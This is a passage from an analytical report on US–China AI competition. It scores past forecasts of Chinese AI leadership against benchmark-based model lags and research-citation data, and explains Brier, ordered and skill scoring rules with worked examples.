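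CAISI is hardly neutral, since part of its job is to help secure "American leadership in AI". But Epoch's index supports its result for this model, scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. CAISI's estimate is less reliable as a measure of China as a whole. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, slightly higher at 151.0. By that score, China was five to six and a half months behind in April. CAISI's own estimate later fell to about six months, when its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model, released in June, to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

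Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reports the US–China gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026), the gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap is probably narrowing, but its measured size depends heavily on which tests are used. In CAISI's results, the same two models were 3% apart on the mathematics tournament and 44% apart on rewriting software.

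### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

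The estimate that the lag is a matter of weeks comes from a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It placed Kimi K3 below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old. Counting back to those two releases gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 used the same method with a preliminary score on Epoch's index. That score put Kimi K3 between American models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while a trend line through all the releases gave 6.1 months. Epoch's later score for Kimi K3 was almost two points higher but still fell between the same two models.

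Epoch's index is a better guide to general capability than the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 objected that 58% of the latter consists of coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. These skills are useful, and developers can train for them directly. Kimi K3 did worse on difficult mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, also found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

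Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability had shrunk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported British government tests in which the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The same testers had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates from the last months of 2026 still disagree. In October the state-owned China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. In late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chip software and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Neither estimate should replace a dated test score, because Zhang was giving a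 judgment and Ahmed a warning.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that a lag in months hides how much of China's capability depends on American models and smuggled chips. Their concern was how far China would fall behind if American companies slowed down. Someone scoring an old forecast doesn't need to separate the two, because a forecast that China would catch up comes true however China does it. The distinction does matter for judging the forecaster's reasons.

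### The standing at the dates forecasters named

The table uses Epoch's scores where they exist. The lag on each date shown is the time since an American model first scored at least as high as the best Chinese model to date, so it grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | GPT-3 (no score) | No model of similar size | Unknown | Unknown |
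| End of 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Yi-34B (117.0) | 9.2 | 9.6 months |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 8.6 | 8.5 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 | 5.9 months |
| Early December 2026 | From Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Disputed | No shared score | Estimates from 2 months upward |

The 2020 row rests on weaker evidence than the others because Epoch's scores start in 2023. Stanford HAI's chart of training compute shows GPT-3 (2020) for the United States and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan (end of 2021) for China. Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but no Chinese developer had a general-purpose language model close to GPT-3 in 2020. China's 2023 figure may be too low because Epoch had no scores for Baidu's chatbot.

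Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch's 90% ranges for the best American and Chinese models do not overlap at the end of 2023 or 2025, but they overlap slightly in September 2026 (159.3–165.8 for Fable 5 and 154.7–159.7 for Kimi K3). So the American lead was less certain in September 2026 than at the two earlier dates, though still much more likely than not.

On every overall measure here, the best publicly available model was American at each date, and the Chinese lag shrank between 2023 and the summer of 2026. A claim that China would have the most capable general-purpose AI by 2020, 2023 or 2025 is therefore wrong by any of these measures. The one piece of contrary evidence is a China Daily report that Stanford's AI Index found American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings since early 2025. But State of AI Report found in mid-2026 that no Chinese model had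 yet reached first place in Arena's main ranking, so any changes of leader were probably on narrower lists or too brief to affect an end-of-year verdict.

Whether China had *caught up* depends on the definition. Under the six-month threshold suggested earlier for Eric Schmidt's claims, China was not level at the end of 2025, became level when Kimi K3 came out, and was only just level on 1 September. Under a three-month threshold, it would not have been level on any scored date. A scorer who accepted a 44% share of Arena votes as parity would have called the countries level in March. China has also led on single tasks such as front-end coding, and Gul describes ByteDance's Seedance as one of the most capable video generators in the world.

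### Other countries and the ownership of DeepMind

Crediting Google DeepMind's models to Britain instead of the United States would change one of these findings. Epoch AI has classified the models inconsistently. The data behind its finding that every frontier model was American lists them under both countries. A later table lists them under only the United States, and another lists Gemini 3 Pro under only Britain.

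Counting DeepMind's models as British would change little. Up to September 2026, a DeepMind model held the top score on Epoch's index only for about 16 days in the spring of 2025 and 23 days that autumn. Crediting those days to Britain would make the claim "every frontier model was American" false, but it would not change which country led at the end of 2023, at the end of 2025 or on 1 September 2026. It also would not support any forecast that China would lead.

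Without DeepMind, Britain is far from the frontier. The best British model in Epoch's data is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023, which scored 116.8 and was built on an American model from Meta. At the end of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 118.0, one point above the best Chinese model. That difference is well within the margin of error, so China was not clearly in second place. Mistral then fell behind. Its best score by September 2026 was 142.5, for a model released in April, and an American model had passed that level 16 months earlier.

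The Gulf's best model also briefly compared well with China's. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in September 2023. Falcon-180B scored 111.7, which beat every Chinese model Epoch had scored until Alibaba's Qwen-14B came out 18 days later. Epoch has no score for any Falcon model released after May 2024.

Epoch's September table has no Canadian or South Korean models, so it doesn't show how far either country is from the frontier. Stanford counted one notable Canadian model in 2025 and five South Korean ones, four of which the research arm of the electronics group LG developed or helped develop. Both countries are probably well behind the United States and China.

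## Scoring rules, worked through on forecasts of research output

Forecasts about research papers are easier to score than forecasts about AI models because some forecasters named a measure and a year, and a few forecasting crowds also gave probabilities. These forecasts are good examples for the scoring rules, which apply equally to vaguer forecasts once a scorer has turned them into checkable claims.

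### Verdicts and hit rates

Most forecasters gave no probability, so a scorer can only give each of their claims a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The outcome measure reached the threshold by the deadline |
| Partly right | The claim came true on some of the chosen measures but not on others, or only part of it came true |
| Wrong | The deadline passed before the measure reached the threshold |
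| Not yet due | The deadline is still ahead, or the data that will decide the claim are incomplete |
| Too vague to score | The claim has no usable measure, threshold or deadline, even with default conventions |

The hit rate is the share of settled claims that were right. It excludes claims marked "not yet due" or "too vague to score". The scorer has to decide beforehand whether a "partly right" claim earns half a point or nothing. Giving half a point raised Air Street's hit rate from 48% to 57%.

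A hit rate can mislead because it doesn't account for how hard the outcomes were to predict. The best public AI model was American at the end of 2020, 2023 and 2025. Someone who knew only which country was ahead in 2019, and predicted no change, would have been right on all three dates.

Counting hits also ignores confidence. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of two friends who both expected the United States to administer 100 million COVID-19 vaccines in President Biden's first 100 days. One put the chance at 60% and the other at 90%. If the country reached that number in time, each friend would have one hit, although the second was much more confident.

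### The Brier score and the persistence baseline

When a forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The friend who said 60% would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't, while the one who said 90% would score 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of claims is the average of their individual scores.

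Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Hit rates don't have this property, since forecasters who are 60% sure can claim to be certain without lowering their expected hit rate.

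When a question has several possible answers, such as which country will come second, the scorer adds up the squared differences for all the answers, which gives a total between 0 and 2. These totals are not comparable with scores for a single yes-or-no claim.

Other questions divide a number into ordered ranges. A forecaster who expected a ratio of 0.8 to 0.9 was nearly right if it turned out to be 0.92 and badly wrong if it turned out to be 2, but the total just described would be the same in both cases if the forecaster had put everything on 0.8 to 0.9. The ordered version looks instead at the cut points between ranges:

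*R* = (1/*K*) × the sum over all *K* cut points of (*F* − *O*)²

For each cut point, *F* is the probability the forecaster gave to a result below it, and *O* is 1 if the result was below it and 0 otherwise. So *R* is the average of *K* ordinary Brier scores. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, describes the equivalent for a continuous quantity, which sums the Brier score over every possible cut point.

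None of these scores has much meaning without a comparison. The skill score supplies one:

*S* = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

For forecasts of which country will lead, the natural baseline is persistence, the forecast that today's leader will still lead at the deadline. If the scorer treats persistence as certain, its Brier score is 0 when the lead holds and 1 when it changes, so its average score is the share of claims in which the lead changed. If the lead changed in two claims out of ten, persistence scores 0.2, and a forecaster who averaged 0.15 has a skill of 0.25.

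If the lead never changed, the persistence baseline has a Brier score of 0 and the skill formula divides by zero, so the skill score works only for a set of claims that includes at least one change of leader. For a single claim, it is better to report the Brier scores of the forecast and the baseline side by side.

The persistence forecast also has to use the same measure as the claim. In early 2019 it predicted that China would lead in the number of AI papers but that the United States would lead in the most-cited ones.

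### The Allen Institute's projection

The best-known forecast about research came from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, in March 2019. Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million AI papers published through 2018, using the Microsoft Academic Graph database. For each year, they ranked the papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the top papers.

By Cady and Etzioni's count, China had published more AI papers than the United States since 2006, but the most-cited papers were still more often American. The American share of the top 10% had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while the Chinese share had risen to 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and extended them until they crossed. China's line passed the American one in 2019 for the top 50% of papers, in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%.

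The time until the two lines cross is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 2.5 points closes in 20 months at 1.5 points a year, but takes five years at half a point a year. A small error in the slope therefore shifts the date of a distant crossing much more than that of a near one. For the top 1%, the two men used five years of data to forecast seven years ahead.

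The forecast came with the condition "if current trends continue", which a scorer should ignore. Two converging lines must cross if both continue, so the forecast could fail only if the trends changed. If the scorer excluded it in that case, it could never be scored as wrong.

The dates to score are those in the study, because the deadline changed as the forecast spread. Etzioni told GeekWire that China would pass the United States in "the top, highest-impact papers" within five years, which means by March 2024 instead of 2025. MIT Technology Review's headline was "China may overtake the US with the best AI research in just two years", although the article gave all three of the study's dates.

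The weakest part of the method was its rule for assigning papers to countries. Cady and Etzioni counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu. They counted it as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of 11 names such as Beijing and Tsinghua. A paper in Simplified Chinese also counted as Chinese.

They acknowledged that this rule counted the Chinese company Alibaba as American. It presumably did the same for any other foreign company with a .com address. It didn't count American government laboratories (.gov) or nonprofits (.org) as American, which would have excluded the Allen Institute's own papers unless a co-author worked elsewhere. Microsoft's large research laboratory in Beijing was missing from the list of leading Chinese institutions, perhaps because of a fault in the database.

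These errors were probably small. Only 5.2% of the American papers had an author at a .com address. If a third of those papers were really Chinese, and the same proportions held among the top 10%, the gap in 2018 would have been about 1.5 points instead of 2.5, and the crossing would have come only a little sooner.

### When China passed the United States

A year later, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) found that China had passed the United States in the top 1% of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute had expected this in 2025.

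Most of the difference probably comes from what counted as an AI paper. Cady and Etzioni used the database's own "artificial intelligence" label. CSET trained a language model on papers that researchers had labelled when posting them to a public archive, then used it to pick out AI papers from three databases. Only 29% of the papers met both definitions. The two teams also assigned 10% of papers to different countries.

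Ties also mattered, because many papers have the same number of citations and the cutoff for the top 1% often falls within a large tied group. Murdick and colleagues included every paper in the tied group, while the Allen Institute didn't say how it handled ties. The choice among CSET's three databases could also move the crossing by one to three years.

CSET's date of 2018 for China passing the United States is hard to reconcile with a later result from CSET's own forecasting site. In 2021 the site ran a question on the ratio of Chinese to American top-1% papers, using the same three databases and a similar classifier. The ratio for 2021 was 0.92, which means the United States was still ahead that year.

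The treatment of joint papers is one possible explanation. Murdick and colleagues removed papers that the United States or China had written with the European Union, and the United States probably lost more papers that way. They also removed papers with both American and Chinese authors, which the forecasting site counted once for each country, but this can't have changed the leader because both countries lost the same number of papers.

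They thought the effect of the rule was small, since only 4% of AI papers had authors from more than one of the three, but it must have been much larger on counts of the most-cited papers. CSET later found that 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019 were American–Chinese collaborations. Across all of science, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, against 10% of its other papers, according to CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports something similar for AI.

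The other datasets mostly suggest that China overtook the United States early, except among the very top papers. CSET's later study found that China matched the United States in the top 5% of papers in 2019, after producing half as many in 2010. In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg found China ahead in the top 10% by 2022. The chart ends there to allow three years for citations to build up.

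Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used a looser definition of high impact, roughly the top quarter of papers. By that measure, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers in 2025 and the United States had 13–14%. These shares are uncertain because Hung also reported an average of about 38 citations for Chinese papers from 2025, which is hard to believe for papers that had been out for a year at most.

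Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists which countries produced each year's 100 most-cited AI papers. A paper with authors from several countries counts once for each country.

| Year of publication | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The American lead shrank by 26 papers in three years because the American count fell by 18 and the Chinese count rose by 8. Extending a straight line through the leads from those four years, as Cady and Etzioni might have done, would put China ahead by two or three papers on the 2025 list. But the 2024 result isn't final, because the list for a recent year can change as citations accumulate.

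The top 100 is a much stricter test than the top 1%. Stanford counted about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, so the top 1% would contain roughly 2,600. Murdick and colleagues noted that China generally does better under looser definitions of a top paper, and the other results fit that pattern. If China was only five papers behind in the top 100, it was quite possibly ahead in the top 1%.

No dataset gives the exact figures for the first two of the Allen Institute's claims, but the same pattern helps in judging them. If China was level in the top 5% in 2019, it was probably already ahead in the top 10% and almost certainly ahead in the top 50%.

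| Claim | Persistence baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China leads in the top 50% in 2019 | United States still leads | Right |
| China leads in the top 10% in 2020 | United States still leads | Right, on CSET's data |
| China leads in the top 1% in 2025 | United States still leads | Not yet due, but probably right |

The verdict on the top 10% is somewhat uncertain. In May 2021 Etzioni and a colleague, Jiangjiang Yang, published an update for the Allen Institute titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research", which CSET cited among the evidence that Chinese papers were gaining influence. The title suggests that, on the institute's own data, China had not yet clearly passed the United States more than a year after the lines were due to cross. A scorer who accepted only those data might therefore mark this claim wrong.

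The claim about the top 1% can't be scored yet because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. With Poleg's three-year allowance, it can be scored at the end of 2028. If CSET's date of 2018 is correct, China will count as ahead by the deadline, but the forecast date for its taking the lead was seven years too late. Etzioni's spoken version was wrong if "highest-impact" means the top 100, because the United States led China by 50 to 34 in 2023.

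Cady and Etzioni beat the persistence forecast on both claims that have been resolved. They deserve some credit, but less than for two independent successes, because both claims came from the same database and method. The gap in the top 10% was also already down to 2.5 points when they made the forecast.

### The 2021 crowd forecast

CSET launched its forecasting site, Foretell, in 2020. The site later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. Its archive of results includes about 200,000 forecasts by 3,433 people. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site gave each forecaster a Brier score and a second score comparing them with the rest of the crowd.

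The ratio of 0.92 was the answer to a RAND Forecasting Initiative question (2021) about the most-cited AI papers. The question offered 15 ranges, from below 0.3 to 2.5 or more. The 78 forecasters gave the most probability, 27%, to the range from 0.8 to 0.9. They gave 22% to the correct range, 0.9 to 1, and a total of 26% to ratios of 1 or more, which would have meant that China was level or ahead.

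The crowd failed on hit rate because the range it considered most likely was wrong. The simplest way to score the crowd's probabilities is to consider only whether China would draw level. The crowd gave this a 26% chance and it didn't happen, so the Brier score is 0.26², or 0.068. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have scored 0. But one question can't show that 26% was too high, because about a quarter of the events that a good forecaster gives a 26% chance should happen.

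The ordered score uses the whole forecast. The published percentages add up to 99 because of rounding, so the figures below use percentages scaled up to total 100. Of the 14 cut points between the 15 ranges, these six account for nearly all of the score.

| Cut point | Crowd's probability of a ratio below it | Was the ratio below it? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% | No | 0.012 |
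| 0.8 | 24% | No | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 52% | No | 0.265 |
| 1.0 | 74% | Yes | 0.069 |
| 1.1 | 84% | Yes | 0.026 |
| 1.25 | 91% | Yes | 0.008 |

The other eight cut points together add only 0.008. The total is about 0.448, and dividing it by 14 gives a score of 0.032. More than half the penalty comes from the cut point at 0.9, which the actual ratio passed by only 0.02.

Someone who gave all 15 ranges equal probability would have scored 0.094, so the crowd's skill against that baseline is 0.66. That baseline is easy to beat, because it implies a 53% chance that China was level or ahead and a 13% chance of a ratio of 2.2 or more, which nobody with access to the earlier figures would have believed.

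Persistence, which here means assigning all the probability to the range that contained the previous year's ratio, is a better test. It would have scored 0 if that range was 0.9 to 1, and 1/14, or 0.071, if it was the range on either side. The crowd scored 0.032, so persistence could have beaten it easily or lost to it by a wide margin, depending on which side of 0.9 the ratio was on in 2020.

The forecast was also very short-range. The question opened on 8 September 2021 and closed on 4 December, by which time 11 months of the year's papers were out. The forecasters were closer to estimating an unpublished statistic than to predicting the future, so their success is weak evidence that forecasts made five or ten years ahead would be accurate.

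CSET planned to track the ratio for three years, but RAND Forecasting Initiative shows that administrators cancelled the 2022 version because the dataset was no longer available. They didn't say which of the three databases they had lost, though it was most likely Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed at the end of 2021. Cady and Etzioni had used the same database, so nobody can now check their forecast for 2025 against it. The closest substitute is its successor, OpenAlex, which Hung and Poleg used.

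Long-range forecasts often risk going unscored. The archive contains 409 published questions but only 298 scored ones. A scorer can reduce this risk by naming a second dataset in advance.

### Three other questions about research

In May 2022 the site's managers introduced questions on AI competition. INFER's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) explains that they had split the subject into research, people and technology, following the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes AI statistics. Two of the research questions were about who would come *second*.

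RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which country or union will have the second most citations* (2022) concerned citations to high-impact AI publications, meaning those cited at more than 1.5 times the average for their field. Its 45 forecasters gave the European Union a 59% chance of coming second and the United States 31%. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles* (2022) used the same threshold to count journal articles. Its 31 forecasters gave the European Union 76% and the United States 20%, and the European Union came second on both questions.

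The crowd put only 2% on China coming second in either question, almost certainly because it expected China to come first. Asking about second place made sense if the managers also thought first place was settled. If so, most of the uncertainty about whether China would lead in research, by this fairly loose measure, had gone by 2022. But counting the European Union as one country also affects the result, since without it the United States might well have been second.

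The remaining question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), was harder. It asked about papers published in 2021 and closed on 1 April of that year, with nine months still to go. Relations between the two governments were poor, but according to the question's introduction, the tension did not seem to have affected research partnerships. The 106 forecasters gave a 21% probability to a share between 15% and 17%, 44% to a share above 17% and up to 19%, and 31% to a higher share. The actual share was between 15% and 17%.

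The crowd was fairly confident in the wrong direction, and its ordered score for this question is 0.166. That is slightly worse than the 0.150 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges.

| Question | Was the favourite answer correct? | Crowd's score | Equal probabilities | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of top-1% papers, 2021 | No | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
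| Second in high-impact citations, 2022 | Yes | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Second in high-impact articles, 2022 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| US papers with a Chinese co-author, 2021 | No | 0.166 | 0.150 | −0.11 |

The first and last rows use the ordered score and the middle two use the total over all the answers, so only the skill column can be compared across all four rows. The crowd's hit rate was two out of four. The two misses have different skill scores, and one scored nearly as well as the first hit.

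The crowd did worst on the question that closed earliest. The other three closed within a month of the end of the year they covered. One would expect a longer horizon to make forecasts worse, but four questions are too few to prove that it caused the failure here.

### How far to trust a trend

From the start, Foretell's founders planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with trends. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how they extended each statistic's past values by a standard formula and subtracted the result from the crowd's forecast. They then divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that a departure from a steady trend counted for more than one of the same size from an erratic trend.

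For example, trade between the United States and China in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection. Dividing that by the interval's width of $71 billion gives a departure of 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected trade to be $142 billion below the projection, but the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. Page and colleagues treated a large departure as a sign that analysts should reconsider their assumptions.

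Comparing a forecast with the extended trend also helps in scoring it, because a forecaster whose numbers match the trend has added nothing to it, however accurate the numbers turn out to be. Hung's figures for all AI papers, highly cited or not, cover 25 years, so they allow a rough test of whether trends in AI research were reliable enough to use as a baseline.

The table shows China's share of the world's AI papers minus the American share, in percentage points. The trend column assumes that the gap changed by the same amount as in the previous five years, and the persistence column assumes that it didn't change. Both columns are calculated from Hung's shares and don't appear in the paper.

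| Year | Actual gap | Trend | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | +13.7 | +13.4 | −4.6 |
| 2015 | +1.4 | +32.1 | +13.7 |
| 2020 | +2.2 | −10.9 | +1.4 |
| 2025 | +23.9 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

The trend forecast was almost exact for 2010 and then missed by 31, 13 and 21 points. Its average error was 16 points, against 13 for persistence. Each method gave the right leader three times out of four. The trend forecast was right that China would take the lead by 2010 but wrong that the United States would regain it by 2020.

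China's share of papers fell from 29% in 2010 to 17% in 2015, then began to rise again. Cady and Etzioni also found a Chinese peak in 2010, but OpenAlex grew out of the database they used, so both sources could contain the same error. Either way, someone who applied the same method to the number of papers in 2015 would have concluded that China was falling behind. Cady and Etzioni benefited from fitting their lines after the decline had ended.

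The dates when one country overtook another are uncertain too. Hung and the Allen Institute both estimate that China passed the United States in the number of AI papers in about 2006. For journal articles alone, the AI Index (2021) dates China's first lead to 2004 and its lasting lead to 2017. Even estimates of the latest shares vary widely. Stanford gives China 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and Hung gives it 33.1%, although both used OpenAlex. The main reason is that Stanford couldn't identify a country for 39% of the publications and left them in the total. Without them, China's share rises to about 29%.

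Extrapolation therefore correctly predicted the direction of Chinese research after 2018 and probably which country would lead. It was much less reliable for predicting the timing and size of the lead.

### From papers to models

Cady and Etzioni made claims only about research, so it would be unfair to mark them wrong because the best models are still American. But they opened with China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and GeekWire reported that Chinese researchers were on track to take the lead "well before that", so readers could easily have taken the forecast to be about AI as a whole.

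The publication argument would have failed as a forecast about models. China passed the United States in highly cited papers sometime between about 2018 and 2022 on most of the broader measures, but the best publicly available model was still American in September 2026, at least four years later. A supporter of the argument could reply that research takes time to turn into products and that the Chinese lag in models did shrink between 2023 and 2026. That is a reasonable defence of the predicted direction, but not of a predicted date unless the supporter also says how long the delay should be.

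One reason for the mismatch is that the totals combined different kinds of research. Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in the top 1% of computer-vision papers in 2017 and of robotics papers in 2019. By 2019 it had not passed the United States in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. The chatbots that later became the most advanced AI systems grew out of that field. CSET's later study found a similar split. American papers were especially prominent in areas such as transformers, the design behind most language models, while China's strengths included surveillance and general computer vision.

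This information was public in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. A forecaster who looked only at language research would have had good reason to expect American companies to lead in language models, though few people knew in 2020 that language models would matter so much.

The other reason is that universities write most of the papers and companies build most of the models. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Yet industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Several leading developers have also stopped disclosing how large their models are or how long they trained them. Work that a company keeps secret earns no citations, so publication counts may have become a worse guide to capability just as the models became more important.

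## Forecasts based on government plans

Other forecasters gave more weight to the Chinese government's plans than to Chinese researchers' publications. They expected China to lead in AI because the government had set that goal and had the money and authority to pursue it. Several of the best-known forecasts of the period relied at least partly on this reasoning.

### The case for believing the plan

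A determined government can help an industry in ways that a market might not. It can set a goal and deadlines, and hold local officials to them. It can also pay for research, give chosen firms data and contracts, and keep foreign rivals out until those firms can compete with them.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt made the fullest case that China's government plans would work for AI, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They wrote that after AlphaGo's victory President Xi Jinping set targets for AI and named five companies as "national champions": Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. The government gave favoured firms subsidies, protection and access to official data. For example, it let the four leading facial-recognition companies use its photographs of more than 1.4 billion citizens. It also set targets that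 made about a hundred large cities compete to install cameras and road sensors, which created customers for the technology.

China had also exceeded past expectations in other industries, which made it reasonable to take Beijing's ambitions in AI seriously. Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) recalled in *The Great Tech Rivalry* that China hardly figured in an American scientific panel's 1999 preview of the coming decades. Time magazine had said in the 1990s that the country was too populous and too poor to become an industrial giant. In 2020 China made 250 million computers, 25 million cars and 1.5 billion smartphones. It was also years ahead of the United States in building 5G mobile networks and had become the leading maker and exporter of green-energy equipment.

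But China's plans had not worked in every industry. Allison and colleagues acknowledged that the United States still dominated semiconductors after a decades-long Chinese campaign. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reported that domestic production met less than 13% of China's demand for integrated circuits, and that China's trade deficit in them had more than doubled since 2005. Biotechnology had been a national priority since the 1980s, yet only 2.5% of the new molecules discovered between 2007 and 2015 came from China, compared with 56.3% from the United States.

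China's plans seem to have worked best when the product already existed and the task was to make it cheaply in large numbers. Surveillance cameras fit that description much better than frontier models, which other companies keep improving. A forecaster who relied on the plan therefore needed a reason to expect AI to turn out like green energy rather than chips.

### Scoring the forecasts

The NSCAI's warning of March 2021 and Nicolas Chaillan's forecast of October 2021 belong with the forecasts of Schmidt and Allison. The Washington Times (2021) quoted the NSCAI's commissioners as saying that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", so the plans were at least part of their case. Chaillan spoke to the Financial Times after resigning as the Pentagon's first chief software officer.

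In the table, the leader is the country with the most capable public model, unless a claim uses a different measure. "A decade" means ten years from the month of publication.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, November 2017 | China has caught up | End of 2020 | None | Wrong |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | China is better than the United States | End of 2025 | None | Wrong |
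| Schmidt, November 2017 | China dominates the AI industries | End of 2030 | None | Not yet due |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | The American lead continues for five years | 1 November 2022 | None | Right |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | The countries are "possibly" level | 1 November 2022 | None | Too vague to score |
| Allison and Schmidt, August 2020 | The United States keeps "a narrow lead" for five years | August 2025 | Current trajectory | Right |
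| Allison and Schmidt, August 2020 | China then passes it "quickly" | August 2030 | Current trajectory | Not yet due |
| Allison and Schmidt, August 2020 | The United States leads in business software, advanced chips and quantum computing | August 2030 | Current path | Not yet due |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | China has what it takes to surpass the United States | March 2031 | Current trends do not change | Too vague to score |
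| Chaillan, October 2021 | The United States has no "fighting chance" against China | October 2036 to October 2041 | None | Not yet due |
| Allison and colleagues, December 2021 | China overtakes the United States in the technologies where it is still behind | December 2031 | Current trajectories | Not yet due |

The first three claims count as Schmidt's only if the dates he listed in 2017 were his own forecast. If so, he has three settled claims and got one right. If he was restating Beijing's goal, which is the better reading, he has one settled claim, and it was right. Besides any use as a prediction, the dates helped him argue for an American national strategy, and he told the CNAS audience that he didn't care whether fear or leadership brought one about.

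The claims for 2020 and 2025 both clearly failed. China had no model close to GPT-3 in 2020 and trailed by more than eight months in 2025. There is no common score for November 2022, but American models led at the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, and there is no sign that China was ahead in between.

A scorer who used the top 10% of papers would mark the 2020 claim correct. There is some case for that measure, because Schmidt was asked about talent and innovation, but papers are a poor measure of who dominates an industry.

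The two failures shouldn't count against Beijing either, because the plan called for world-leading levels in only some areas by 2025. China arguably met that target early. Allison and Schmidt noted that Chinese teams took the top five places in an international facial-recognition competition in 2018.

Allison and Schmidt's own forecast has done better so far. The American lead did last until August 2025, although "narrow" has no agreed meaning. The claim that China would then "quickly" pass the United States has no date, so the table uses the essay's broader statement that China was on course to overtake within the decade. If "quickly" meant within a year, the claim was wrong by August 2026.

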